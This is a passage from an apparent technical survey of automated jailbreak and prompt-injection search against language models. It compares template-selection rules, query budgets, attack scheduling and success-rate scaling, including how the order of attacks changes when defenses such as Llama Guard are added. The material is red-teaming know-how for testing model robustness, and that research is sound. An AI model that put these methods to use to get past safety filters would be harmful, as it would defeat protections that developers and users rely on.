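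The extra techniques could be new labels for much the same text. To guard against this, Damianakis and Psounis labelled every successful injection from its text after the run, ignoring which technique the search had intended. They also compared the tools at 98 successes each, where the broad search covered 22.9 techniques on average and the best competing tool covered 20.4. By their measure of distance in meaning, the broad search was the most varied on scenarios that the seed couldn't break, but one competitor matched or beat it over all scenarios.

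Breadth matters most when a tester wants to find a model's weakest point. In one test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general search had evidently not fully exploited that technique.

### Graded judge scores

Unlike GPTFuzzer's judge, a graded judge could score a partial refusal higher than a full one, so the search could keep the template that produced the partial refusal.

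Samvelyan and colleagues argue against using a fixed scale to decide which prompts to keep. Once a prompt has the top score, a better one can't score higher. Language models also agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one, and a search for high scores may exploit the judge's mistakes. Rainbow Teaming's judge therefore compares responses in pairs, repeating each comparison with the order swapped and taking a majority vote. The search still uses a graded score to allocate effort. It favours cells whose current prompts have a low probability of being unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

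If a target refuses nearly everything, few prompts would reach the top of any scale. The harder problem is that a judge comparing two flat refusals has almost no basis for choosing between them, so repeated votes may use more compute without improving the choice.

A search can also measure progress by counting successes over many questions, as GPTFuzzer does in its multi-question campaigns. In *TemplateFuzz*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mutate the formatting that surrounds a conversation and use the attack success rate to guide the search, while trying to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. The success rate stays at zero until a template has worked at least once.

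When an injection fails, the judge in AUTOPI picks a reason from a fixed list, such as the agent treating the injection as data and ignoring it, and adds a sentence of explanation for the model that writes the next attempt. Damianakis and Psounis used this feedback whenever they reworked a failed injection, so their results don't show how much it helps.

A direct test of graded scores would compare high-scoring and low-scoring refused templates by making the same number of mutants from each template and counting the jailbreaks in each group. With 20 templates per group and 25 mutants per template, the test would need 1,000 queries, or about 21 cents at the cost per query that Yu and colleagues reported. That sample would probably be large enough to tell a 5% success rate from a 2% one, but far too small if only one mutant in a thousand succeeds.

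### Corpus minimization for prompts

Once a tester has chosen the features, a set-cover algorithm can minimize a collection of prompts the same way it minimizes a collection of files, using features instead of transitions. The number of prompts that remain depends largely on which features the tester chose.

Discarding prompts with repeated top-k patterns would remove none of Zhou and colleagues' 1,500 everyday questions, because each had a different pattern in the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. By contrast, in Ren and colleagues' experiments, neuron coverage with a low threshold failed to distinguish a varied set of texts from near-copies of a small sample, because both sets activated essentially every neuron in BERT, a small language model.

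Set cover also requires a measure that never falls when the tester adds a prompt. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that neural coverage can fall when tests are added, and that its value can depend on the order of the tests. In Ren and colleagues' data, adding texts that caused errors lowered neural coverage on Llama-2 from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177.

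In a grid where every prompt belongs to one cell, minimization means keeping one prompt per cell. If a prompt can use several techniques, set cover becomes useful, but it may replace five simple prompts with one that combines all their techniques. The tester then can't tell which techniques made the prompt work. A graded score can't identify duplicates, since the ten highest-scoring prompts might be ten versions of the same one.

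Zhou and colleagues tried a simple filter that discards any prompt adding less neuron coverage than the average paraphrase does. On three models, it correctly discarded between 73% and 92% of paraphrased everyday questions and kept between 78% and 98% of jailbreak prompts. In the worst case, it lost 112 of 500 jailbreak prompts. The test also didn't check whether the filter can recognise two jailbreak prompts as versions of each other, which matters most for a jailbreak corpus.

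If the features miss what makes a prompt work, minimization can discard the only prompt that exposes a particular weakness. In an experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues, even 15 full grids did not find all the ways to get an unsafe response from Llama 2-chat 7B. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the grids. The success rate of prompts from the other three then fell from 92% to 0.3%, which suggests that the grids had a lot in common. But a new search on the retrained model, with the same categories, still reached 39%.

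Safety training on a narrow collection of attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In a study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, adding attacks clustered around two templates to a model's safety training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The prompts in Rainbow Teaming's grids worked about half as often on other models as on the model the search had attacked, so a prompt that looks redundant on one model may be useful on another. Text takes up little storage space, so a tester can search from a minimized pool and keep the full collection to try again on the next version of the model.

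## Component experiments in mutation-based jailbreak search

A search that cannot measure coverage still needs a way to choose which template to alter next. GPTFuzzer bases this choice on how well each template has worked so far. In 2023 Yu and colleagues tested this selection method with an ablation, an experiment that replaces one component of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. Ablations in later projects also tested how the query budget was divided.

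### Four rules for picking a template

Random selection gives every template in the pool the same chance. Round-robin works through the pool in order, as AFL does with its queue. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives each template the score

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

and picks the template with the highest. Here r̄ is the template's average reward, n is the number of times the search has picked it, N is the total number of iterations, and c sets how much the search explores. In a multi-question campaign, the reward for one pick is the share of questions that the new mutant jailbreaks.

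Suppose N is 200 and c is 0.5. A template with nine picks and an average reward of 0.25 scores 0.76. A template with one pick and no success scores 1.15, so the search tries it again. After three more failures its score is 0.73, and the search goes back to the first template. A template with no picks scores 1.63, so the search usually picks a newly added template next. If that template's mutant also succeeds, the search picks the mutant next, and UCB can follow a single family of templates for a long time.

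GPTFuzzer's default rule is a tree search, which Yu and colleagues call MCTS-Explore. The tree records which template came from which:

1. Start at the root, whose children are the starting templates.
2. Move to the child with the highest UCB score, computed within its own branch.
3. With a fixed probability, stop there. Otherwise repeat step 2 until the current template has no children.
4. Mutate that template and test the mutant.
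5. Average the mutant's reward into the record of every template on the path, so that ancestors share the credit.

Ordinary tree search always continues to the end of a branch. GPTFuzzer has some chance of stopping early in step 3, so it can return to older templates that already have descendants.

GPTFuzzer also penalises long lineages, which pushes the search towards other families. Before it records a positive reward, it subtracts α times the length of the path, but never lets the result fall below a minimum β. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.2, for example, a mutant that jailbreaks 60 of 100 questions receives 0.3 on a path of length 3 and 0.2 on a path of length 6. As a side effect of the minimum, a mutant that jailbreaks a single question also receives 0.2.

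### Rewarding success and rewarding rarity

UCB selects templates more often when their mutants have succeeded, whereas AFLFast generates more mutants from seeds on rare paths, whether or not anything has crashed there. Bandit algorithms do not explain this difference, because some software fuzzers use them too. Those fuzzers reward a seed for leading to new coverage, as Yu and colleagues point out in the 2024 version of their paper.

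Suppose template A jailbreaks 40 of 100 questions, and its mutants mostly jailbreak the same 40. Template B jailbreaks only two, but no other template has jailbroken either of them. UCB will soon select A more often than B, while a rule that rewarded rare successes would favor B.

Preferring A makes sense for a tester who wants a few templates that work on many questions. GPTFuzzer's main measures reflect this goal. Top-1 ASR is the share of questions jailbroken by the best template, and top-5 ASR is the share jailbroken by at least one of the best five. A tester who wants to find every question on which the model can fail has reason to prefer B. That goal is closer to the aim of software fuzzing, where further inputs that trigger the same bug are of little value.

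Rewarding success also assumes that successful templates produce successful mutants, an assumption software fuzzers don't need. Yu and colleagues reason that new templates inherit the qualities of their parents, but warn that most new templates then descend from a few ancestors. The lineage penalty is meant to limit this, but it is based only on ancestry, so switching between two unrelated families counts as variety even if both exploit the same weakness.

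### The 2023 comparison

Yu and colleagues tested each rule in a separate campaign against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each campaign started from all 77 human-written templates and used 50,000 queries on 100 questions. The model dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

| Selection rule | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% |
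| Round-robin | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| Tree search | 60% | 87% |

Random selection and round-robin achieved little with their 50,000 queries. The best five human-written templates had already jailbroken 47% of the questions without any search. Both methods probably did poorly because 47 of the 77 starting templates had not worked on any question, so about 61% of the picks at the start were templates that had never worked.

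UCB's lead over random selection is 26 points in top-5 ASR, which is too large for the choice of questions to explain. The tree search's lead over UCB is much less certain. The standard error of a rate measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. This is about 4 points for UCB's 81% and 3 for the tree search's 87%, which makes the standard error of the difference about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the six-point lead therefore runs from −4 to +16 points. For the five-point lead in top-1 ASR, it runs from −9 to +19.

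Both rules faced the same questions, so comparing them question by question could be more precise. In the case most favourable to the tree search, it succeeded on every question that UCB did and on six more. If the two rules are equally good, a split as uneven as six to nil has about a 3% probability. If UCB succeeded on even one question where the tree search failed, the split would be seven to one and the probability would rise to 7%. For top-1 ASR, even the most favourable split, five to nil, has a 6% probability.

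These calculations account only for chance in which questions are in the set. The search is also random, because a language model writes the mutants, and Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their family tree for UCB was extremely lopsided, while the one for the tree search was more balanced. That fits their explanation that UCB neglects too many seeds, but each rule again has only one tree.

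GPTFuzzer also reports runs with one mutation operator at a time. Top-5 ASR ranged from 49% to 72%, compared with 87% for all five operators together, so a good selection rule did not make up for a lack of variety in the mutants. One of these runs has the same pair of results as random selection, 37% and 55%. This may be a coincidence, and repeating either run would have settled it.

The gap between random selection and UCB is surprising because random selection was hard to beat in the software experiments. In software fuzzing, code counts as new only once, so a seed's mutants get no credit for reaching the same code again. A jailbreak template that worked on 30 questions can pass on whatever made it work to its mutants, and GPTFuzzer gives them full credit for jailbreaking the same 30 questions.

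### Starting templates

For 46 of the 100 questions, no human-written template had jailbroken Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yu and colleagues ran a single-question campaign on each of these, with a limit of 500 queries, and varied the starting templates. They repeated the comparison in multi-question campaigns on all 100 questions.

| Starting templates | Resistant questions jailbroken | Average queries | Jailbreaks per query | Top-1 ASR, multi-question | Top-5 ASR, multi-question |
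|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best five | 46 of 46 | 22 | 4.45% | 57% | 96% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 0.93% | 47% | 90% |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 0.53% | 60% | 87% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 0.13% | 53% | 93% |

The success rates per query are calculated from the other columns, assuming the averages count each failure as 500 queries. If the averages cover only successes, the lowest rate becomes 0.10% and the order stays the same.

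A query was about 35 times as likely to produce a jailbreak with the best five templates as with the 47 that had never worked, and about eight times as likely as with all 77. The best five had been chosen for their success on other questions and had failed on these 46, yet their mutants did far better here than mutants of the other templates. This is good evidence that a template's success carries over to its mutants, an assumption UCB depends on.

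In these single-question campaigns, the selection rule could hardly have mattered, and how the queries were allocated depended on the starting templates. Every reward is zero until the search ends, so if each question starts with a fresh pool, a template's UCB score depends only on how often it has been picked. UCB therefore picks the least-used template each time, which amounts to round-robin. The tree search does the same because no template has any children yet.

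With 50,000 queries the pattern reverses. Changing the selection rule moved top-5 ASR by up to 32 points, while changing the starting templates moved it by nine. The tree search apparently had enough queries to turn bad templates into good ones. The 47 templates that had never worked even scored higher than the full set of 77, which includes them. Unless useless templates are better starting points than useful ones, a six-point difference between two runs can arise by chance. The tree search led UCB by six points, so that lead may also be due to chance.

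Having too few seeds can also limit a search. On Vicuna-7B, all but one of the human-written templates had worked at least once. When Yu and colleagues started from only the template that had never worked, the search reached a top-1 ASR of around 40% and a top-5 ASR of just over 65%. Both were lower than on Llama-2, a more resistant model, where the search started from 47 templates that had never worked there.

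The average of 22 queries excludes those used to find the best five templates. Yu and colleagues identified them by testing all 77 templates on all 100 questions, which took 7,700 queries. Starting from the best five instead of the full set saved about 155 queries per resistant question, so the test reduces the total number of queries only after about 50 such questions. A smaller test would probably be enough. Trying each template on ten questions would take 770 queries, and the best human-written template, which worked on 20 of the 100 questions, would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

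### Dropping solved questions and giving up early

Goel, Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2025) built *TURBOFUZZLLM* by modifying GPTFuzzer to make it more efficient. They had noticed that GPTFuzzer's templates often jailbroke the same questions and left the harder ones unsolved. Their version removes a question from the list once any template has jailbroken it, so a new template earns reward only for unsolved questions.

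This makes the reward similar to AFL's rule for keeping seeds, with questions in place of code transitions. In the earlier example, template A's mutants would get no reward once their 40 questions were gone. The search can reward novelty without access to the model's internals, but only as many kinds of novelty as there are questions on the list.

Goel and colleagues tested the components on GPT-4o with 200 questions and a shared budget of 4,000 queries. In this comparison, GPTFuzzer used the same judge and mutating model and also dropped solved questions. The queries per jailbreak in the next table include those spent on questions the search never solved.

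| Configuration | Questions jailbroken | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 20.3 |
| Tree search in place of its bandit | 72% | 27.6 |
| Random choice of operator | 75% | 26.5 |
| Both of these changes | 76% | 26.1 |
| No warm-up | 93% | 21.4 |
| No early exit | 31% | 65.6 |
| No warm-up and no early exit | 42% | 47.9 |
| Full TurboFuzzLLM, 20,000 queries | 100% | 29.3 |
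| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73.3 |
| GPTFuzzer, 20,000 queries | 69% | 144.0 |

Early exit made the largest difference. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every question, so with 200 questions, 4,000 queries cover about 20 templates at first. TurboFuzzLLM abandons a template after it fails on a tenth of the questions in a row, which means 20 failures at the start and never fewer than four. The same 4,000 queries can then test up to 200 useless templates instead of 20.

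The rule rarely discards a good template. A template that works on 20% of the questions has only about a 1% chance of failing on all of the first 20, while one that works on 1% has an 82% chance. AFLFast applies similar reasoning when it makes only a few mutants from a new seed and adds more on later visits, but TurboFuzzLLM saves effort by limiting the questions per template.

The warm-up runs the original templates before any mutation begins. It solves the easy questions and gives the selection rules some data to start from. Without early exit, the warm-up lowered success from 42% to 31%, probably because each original template could use up to 200 queries, so about 20 of them would exhaust the budget before the search made any mutants.

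TurboFuzzLLM's bandit keeps a value for each template and usually picks templates at random, favouring those with higher values. After each use, a template's value moves 30% of the way towards its latest success rate, so after ten uses the original value has less than 3% of its weight left. GPTFuzzer's tree search averages over a template's whole history, so it can keep favouring a template that did well on easy questions after those questions have left the list. This may explain why the bandit did better.

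The results don't fully support that explanation. With learned operator choice, the bandit reached 98% and the tree search 72%, but with random operator choice they reached 75% and 76%. Either the two learned rules help only in combination, or the 98% is partly due to luck. Goel and colleagues report only one figure per configuration, so we can't tell which from their table.

The last few questions take many queries to solve. TurboFuzzLLM solved 196 questions with just under 4,000 queries, and in the longer run it solved all 200 with about 5,900. If the longer run went much like the shorter one, the last four questions took about 470 queries each. GPTFuzzer gained more from the extra queries, going from 56 questions to 138. Its low score at 4,000 queries is partly due to the small budget, because a tree search that has tested only a few dozen templates has little data on which families are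 worth pursuing.

### A cheap first stage

*PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts its search with no templates, and a language model writes the first ones for each question. In the first stage, every question gets up to ten attempts. A template that succeeds joins the pool, and its question is finished. The remaining questions go to a second stage, where GPTFuzzer's tree search picks templates from the pool and each question can use the rest of its 100 queries.

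Gong and colleagues compared the search with and without the first stage on seven models. On three of them, the success rate was at least 98% either way, and the table shows the other four. The paper's average query counts leave out failures, so the table's query columns are recalculated to count 100 queries for each failed question.

| Target | Success without first stage | Success with first stage | Queries per jailbreak without | Queries per jailbreak with |
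|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46% | 58% | 141 | 110 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 90% | 38 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 80% | 55 | 52 |
| Gemini-Pro | 72% | 82% | 58 | 47 |

The paper's own averages suggest the opposite. On GPT-4, for example, adding the first stage raises the average from 20 queries to 27. But these averages cover only successes, so they rise whenever a search starts to solve harder questions, and they would be lowest for a search that solved only the easiest ones.

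Removing easy questions early frees no queries here, because each question has its own limit and stops at its first success. The gain, if real, must come from the template pool, which holds templates that worked on all the easy questions by the time the search returns to a hard one. In a single pass, the pool would be almost empty when the search reached a hard question near the top of the list. In TurboFuzzLLM, all questions share one query budget, so clearing the easy ones with few queries leaves more for the rest.

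Another experiment in the same paper shows how noisy these results are. A larger query budget should add successes and rarely remove any, but success on Gemini-Pro went from 60% at 50 queries per question to 56% at 75, 82% at 100, 72% at 125 and 68% at 150. Continuing the same search cannot explain the jump from 56% to 82%. Each additional success would have taken at least 76 queries, which would raise the overall average to at least 36, but the reported average is 25. The runs must have differed by chance or in their conditions. Swings of this size are larger than the first stage's gain on any of the four models.

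Mean success across all seven models rose with the first-stage limit, from 84.9% at 5 attempts to 86.9% at 10, 88.6% at 15 and 89.4% at 20. Results for individual models were less steady. At most steps, no model improved by more than a few points, and two did worse with a limit of 20 attempts than with 15.

### Learning before searching

TemplateFuzz, the tool by Shen and colleagues that mutates the formatting around a conversation, tries random combinations of its mutation operators before the main search. For each operator, it calculates the average success rate of the combinations that include it. It then uses these averages as the initial odds of picking each operator. This preparation takes as much effort as 30 rounds of the main search, in which each round tests one new template on 520 questions.

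TemplateFuzz also changes GPTFuzzer's tree search. Shen and colleagues found that adding every mutant makes the tree grow quickly and leads to redundant work. They add a template only if its success rate is above average and it barely affects the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, and they periodically prune templates that score poorly or have stopped leading to improvements. This is a form of corpus minimization based on success instead of coverage. It keeps the pool small but can easily discard the only template that works on an unusual question.

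On Llama-2-7B-Chat, over 100 rounds, they compared the full search with three variants:

| Search | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95.6% | 100% |
| No preparation | 87.9% | 100% |
| Genetic algorithm | 83.3% | 98.1% |
| Random choice | 74.0% | 86.4% |

With 520 questions, the standard errors are below two points, so the particular set of questions does not explain the differences in top-1 ASR. Random choice came last on both measures. However, the random variant picks both the template and the operator at random, so its 22-point deficit in top-1 ASR does not measure the effect of seed scheduling alone. The experiment also does not test the pruning separately.

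Shen and colleagues also re-ran GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM, and which one did better depended on the test. In single-question campaigns on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with at most 100 queries for each of 50 questions, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 questions and GPTFuzzer on 15. In multi-question campaigns on twelve models, with 100 rounds on 520 questions, the reported margins imply an average top-5 ASR of about 89% for GPTFuzzer and 84% for TurboFuzzLLM. Their top-1 averages differed by no more than a percentage point.

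The larger budget probably accounts for part of this reversal, since early exit saves less when the budget is large enough to test every template in full. The measure may account for the rest. Top-1 and top-5 ASR favor templates that work on many questions, including questions that other templates have already jailbroken. If the re-run kept TurboFuzzLLM's rule of dropping solved questions, its search gave templates no credit for those repeat successes.

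## Experiments on dividing a limited budget among known attacks

GPTFuzzer and its successors write new templates as they search. Many testers, however, already have a collection of published attacks and only need to decide which to try first on a new model. A scheduler for a fixed collection saves attempts by moving the attacks that will work towards the front of the list, but it can't improve them.

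*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares four ways of ordering 30 known attacks. For each harmful question, the tester tries the attacks in order until one succeeds or five have failed. The main measure is Success@5, the share of questions jailbroken within five attempts. The test uses the 100 questions in JailbreakBench, a public collection. The attacks' past success rates come from 50 other questions.

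The experiment targeted DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. It also tested GPT-5.2 with three defenses, one at a time. Backtranslation infers the user's real request from the model's response. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, because many jailbreaks stop working after small changes. Llama Guard, the safety classifier that Rainbow Teaming used for scoring, here blocks what it classifies as unsafe.

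The four policies use different information:

- Past success sorts the attacks by their earlier success rates and uses the same order for every question.
- Language-model ranking has GPT-4o write a new order for each question. GPT-4o sees the question, the past rates, and descriptions of the target and the attacks. Its instructions put the fit between attack and question first, and ask for different kinds of attack near the top.
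- Thompson sampling starts from the past rates and updates them after every question.
- The combined policy starts from GPT-4o's order and moves attacks up or down according to the results so far.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm, like UCB. Before each question, it draws a random guess at every attack's success rate and sorts the attacks by these guesses. Each guess comes from a beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α for successes and β for failures. For an attack with past success rate p, the experiment sets

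α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1.

After the question, the tester adds one to the α of each attack that succeeded and one to the β of each attack that failed. Untried attacks keep their values. An attack's guesses average α/(α + β) and vary less as its counts grow. An attack with few trials therefore sometimes gets a high guess and is tried.

An attack with a past success rate of 80% starts with α = 5 and β = 2, for an average estimate of 0.71. One with a past rate of 60% starts with α = 4 and β = 3, for an average of 0.57. If a new defense blocks the first attack, two failures lower its average to 5/9, or 0.56, just below the second attack's. The past rates came from 50 questions but count as only five, so new results quickly outweigh them.

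The combined policy is much slower to change its mind. It gives each attack the score

score = (31 − position) + ln((1 + successes) / (1 + failures)),

where the position is the attack's place in GPT-4o's order. With 100 questions, an attack can fail at most 99 times before the last one, which lowers its score by 4.6. An attack that GPT-4o puts tenth or lower on every question will therefore never get one of the five attempts, even if everything above it keeps failing.

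### Old rankings and new defenses

Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of questions jailbroken on GPT-5.2 at the first attempt, then within five attempts.

| Added defense | Past success | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 / 77.0 | 39.0 / 79.0 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44.0 / 79.8 |
| Backtranslation | 12.0 / 62.0 | 31.0 / 67.0 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39.0 / 67.0 |
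| SmoothLLM | 27.0 / 51.0 | 27.0 / 54.0 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55.0 |
| Llama Guard | 3.0 / 19.0 | 5.0 / 28.0 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14.0 / 34.6 |

With no added defense, the policies are within three points of each other on Success@5. The standard error for 100 questions is about four points, so this gap is not evidence that the policies differ. The same is true with SmoothLLM as the defense.

Llama Guard made the old ranking nearly useless. The top-ranked attack fell out of the top ten, and the seventh became the best. Sorting by past success reached 19% after three attempts and had not improved after five. The combined policy reached 34.6%, a lead of nearly 16 points. Both policies faced the same questions, and the standard error of the difference would be about six points if the results were independent, so the lead is probably real.

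GPT-4o's prompt doesn't mention the defense, so its ranking can't have accounted for what Llama Guard would block. Its lead over ranking by past success must come from matching attacks to questions or from putting different kinds of attack near the top. Variety would help because if a defense blocks one kind of attack, five attacks of that kind all fail. The experiment did not test the two instructions separately.

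Under Backtranslation, the combined policy mostly helped attacks succeed in fewer attempts. It more than tripled success at the first attempt but added only five points to Success@5.

Learning from feedback can also lower the success rate. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the old ranking succeeded at the first attempt on 92% of questions, and Thompson sampling on 86.2%. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 59% and 49.8%. When the past rates are still accurate, trying a less proven attack is likely to waste a turn.

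### Starting without past data

On GPT-5.2 with no added defense, removing the past rates lowered Success@5 from 77% to 19% for the first policy, which then had to use a random order. GPT-4o's ranking, based only on the descriptions, reached 55%. Thompson sampling reached 64% and the combined policy 61%.

However, collecting past rates by running 30 attacks on 50 questions takes 1,500 attempts, while the whole test of 100 questions uses at most 500. Collecting them makes sense for a tester who will reuse them on many questions, but the Llama Guard results show that they can stop being useful when the defense changes.

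Thompson sampling's Success@5 also varied by 2 to 8 points with the order in which the questions arrived, and by 7 points under Llama Guard. The combined policy varied by no more than 2, probably because feedback can move an attack only a few places. The results without past data probably come from single runs, because they are all whole numbers and averages over five question orders seldom are. The three-point gap between Thompson sampling and the combined policy is too small to rank them.

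### When the scheduler costs more than the attacks

As in software fuzzing, a scheduler has to save more time than it uses. Sorting 30 attacks by a formula takes almost no time, but a scheduler that calls a language model can easily take too long to be worth using.

With no added defense, GPT-4o used 11,885 tokens per question to rank the attacks. The attacks themselves used 3,535 tokens per question when sorted by past success and 2,446 under the combined policy, so the ranking used about 11 times as many tokens as it saved. Thompson sampling, which makes no language-model calls, reduced the attacks' use to 2,426 tokens per question.

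Dividing each policy's total tokens by its successes gives the cost of one jailbroken question, including what the policy spent on questions it never solved:

| Policy | Tokens per jailbroken question, no added defense | Tokens per jailbroken question, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | 4,600 | 70,100 |
| Language-model ranking | 19,300 | 114,500 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,100 | 45,500 |
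| Combined | 18,000 | 65,200 |

These totals treat all tokens alike, though GPT-4o's may be priced differently from the target's. About 90% of GPT-4o's input was the same from one question to the next, and providers charge less for such cached text. If cached tokens were free and left out of the totals, the combined policy would need about 4,600 tokens per jailbroken question with no added defense, the same as sorting by past success and well above Thompson sampling. Under Llama Guard, it would need about 34,500, the fewest of the four.

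The tester could instead use the scheduler's tokens for more attacks. With no added defense, an attempt used about 1,360 tokens, so one ranking by GPT-4o used as many tokens as nearly nine attempts. Going from three attempts to five had raised success from 69% to 77%, and nine more would very likely have raised it by more than the two or three points gained from the ranking. Under Llama Guard, an attempt used about 2,900 tokens, and a ranking used as many as four attempts. The fourth and fifth attacks in the old order had not raised success there, so a better order helped more than extra attempts would have.

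### Learning on practice questions

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) gave their bandits much more data. They collected 70 jailbreaks and tested them on 15 open models. In a practice phase, the bandit picked one jailbreak for each of 9,036 questions and learned from the results. Shukla and colleagues then stopped the learning and had the bandit pick a jailbreak for each of 1,239 new questions.

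With one attempt per question, Thompson sampling succeeded 37 percentage points more often than picking jailbreaks uniformly at random. With five different jailbreaks per question, the best average success rate was 97%. These questions were fairly easy, since 44% of them on average needed no jailbreak.

The bandits were most useful on models that differed from the rest. On gpt-oss-20b, a jailbreak with one of the best averages across all 15 models worked on only 6% of questions, while Thompson sampling reached 49%. A tester who relied on results from other models would have started with the wrong attack, as happened with the old ranking under Llama Guard.

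A simpler method might do as well. For the same number of queries, a tester could try all 70 jailbreaks on 129 questions and keep the one with the most successes. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky choice of questions can lead the tester to a poor jailbreak. They deliberately searched for an order of questions that would cause this, and found one for one model. With that order, the tester would choose a jailbreak with a success rate of 5.1%, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. If the tester instead draws the 129 questions at random, the standard error of each measured success rate is at most 4.4 points, so the tester would almost never choose a 5% jailbreak over one that works on two thirds of questions.

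An experiment whose practice and test questions covered different subjects gives better evidence for bandits. Thompson sampling averaged 84.6%. A method that used the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every practice question averaged 86.2%, less than two points higher, but needed 70 times as many queries.

In the same experiment, the three bandits that considered each question's content averaged between 47% and 70%. Shukla and colleagues are not sure why they did worse. GPT-4o's ranking did benefit from seeing the question, possibly because GPT-4o also had a description of how each attack works, whereas these bandits had to learn from successes and failures which attacks suit which questions.

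Without the practice phase, the bandits' success rates dropped sharply. The 1,239 test questions allow only about 18 trials per jailbreak. Practice on a related model can substitute for practice on the target. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, odds learned on the 12-billion-parameter version gave a success rate only two points lower than odds learned on the larger model itself. This doesn't always work well, however. Odds learned on an open Llama model gave a success rate of just 21% on Grok, a commercial model.

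### Many rewrites or many techniques

Damianakis and Psounis also recorded how success grew with budget for the two searches in AutoPI, their prompt-injection tool. One search reworks a single seed, and the other tries many techniques.

On the main benchmark with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the seed alone broke 10.4% of scenarios. Trying every sub-technique once raised this to 24.4% after 133 attempts, and rewriting each failure three times raised it to 42.9% after 529. Rewriting only the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios after 529 attempts and 68.2% after 601.

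In scenarios where the seed had failed, the search needed about 420 attempts per success when it rewrote the seed, about 680 in the single pass over the sub-techniques, and about 1,200 in the rewriting stage that followed. A tester who wants only a high success rate should therefore start with a strong seed if one exists. Running the broad search as well brought the total to 70.6%, only 2.4 points more than rewriting the seed alone.

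Each additional scenario takes more attempts to break as the search goes on. In the last 72 attempts of the seed search, from 529 to 601, each additional scenario took about 2,000 attempts. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, the seed broke 4 of 97 scenarios. Each search then made more than 40,000 further attempts and broke two more.

The number of attempts can also be a misleading measure of efficiency, because one tool's attempt may use far more computing than another's. A competing tool broke 57.3% of the main benchmark's scenarios with only 32 attempts per scenario, but each attempt used about 14 seconds of graphics-processor time, compared with 0.6 for AutoPI. The 601-attempt seed search used less computing in total and broke more scenarios.

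### What more attempts can buy

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the returns from a longer search shrink, using more than four CPU-years of campaigns on nearly 300 programs. They found that a fuzzer that is twice as fast finds the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug in a fixed time requires multiplying the speed again. Suppose a company's fuzzers have stopped finding bugs, and a hundred times as many machines then find five new ones. Finding the next five would take another hundredfold increase.

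Böhme and Falk explain this with a formula. If a random input triggers bug i with probability p_i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

Fuzzing finds common bugs early, so the ones that remain are mostly rare. Each tenfold increase in inputs finds roughly the same number of new bugs if bugs are spread evenly across tenfold ranges of probability, with as many triggered by 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 inputs as by 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

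The pattern has exceptions. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, while coverage of libxml2 suddenly sped up late in the campaign. Böhme and Falk also simulated extra machines by compressing the time scale of recorded runs, which assumes that the machines share seeds perfectly. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that its parallel fuzzer's speedup exceeded the number of machines, and suggests that this may cast doubt on the law. But UltraFuzz also changes how the machines divide the work, whereas the law describes the same fuzzer running faster.

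The formula also applies to jailbreaks. With questions in place of bugs, S(n) divided by the number of questions is the expected attack success rate after n independent attempts on each question. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured this rate for a simple attack that makes random changes to a prompt and tries again until one version works. The results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

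where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data. To take an invented case, let b be 0.5 and let 100 attempts jailbreak 50% of questions. Quadrupling the attempts halves −log(ASR), so 400 attempts jailbreak 71% and 1,600 jailbreak 84%. The paper used the fitted curve to forecast success from a tenth of the attempts.

This looks more encouraging than Böhme and Falk's law, partly because the researchers count different things. In the example, one fourfold increase adds 21 solved questions out of 100, and the next adds 13. The number of new successes per doubling has to fall eventually because the list of questions is finite, whereas fuzzers can keep finding rare bugs in a large program for a very long time.

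### Forecasting from a short run

A newer paper, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), disputes the power law. Biroli ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 prompts and tracked the share of prompts that no attempt had jailbroken. Under a power law, the exponent is constant, so this share would fall by the same proportion each time the number of attempts doubled. Instead, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Doubling the attempts jailbreaks 7% of the remaining prompts when the exponent is 0.1 and 75% when it is 2. A forecast that assumes the exponent stays at its early value will therefore make the model look safer than it is.

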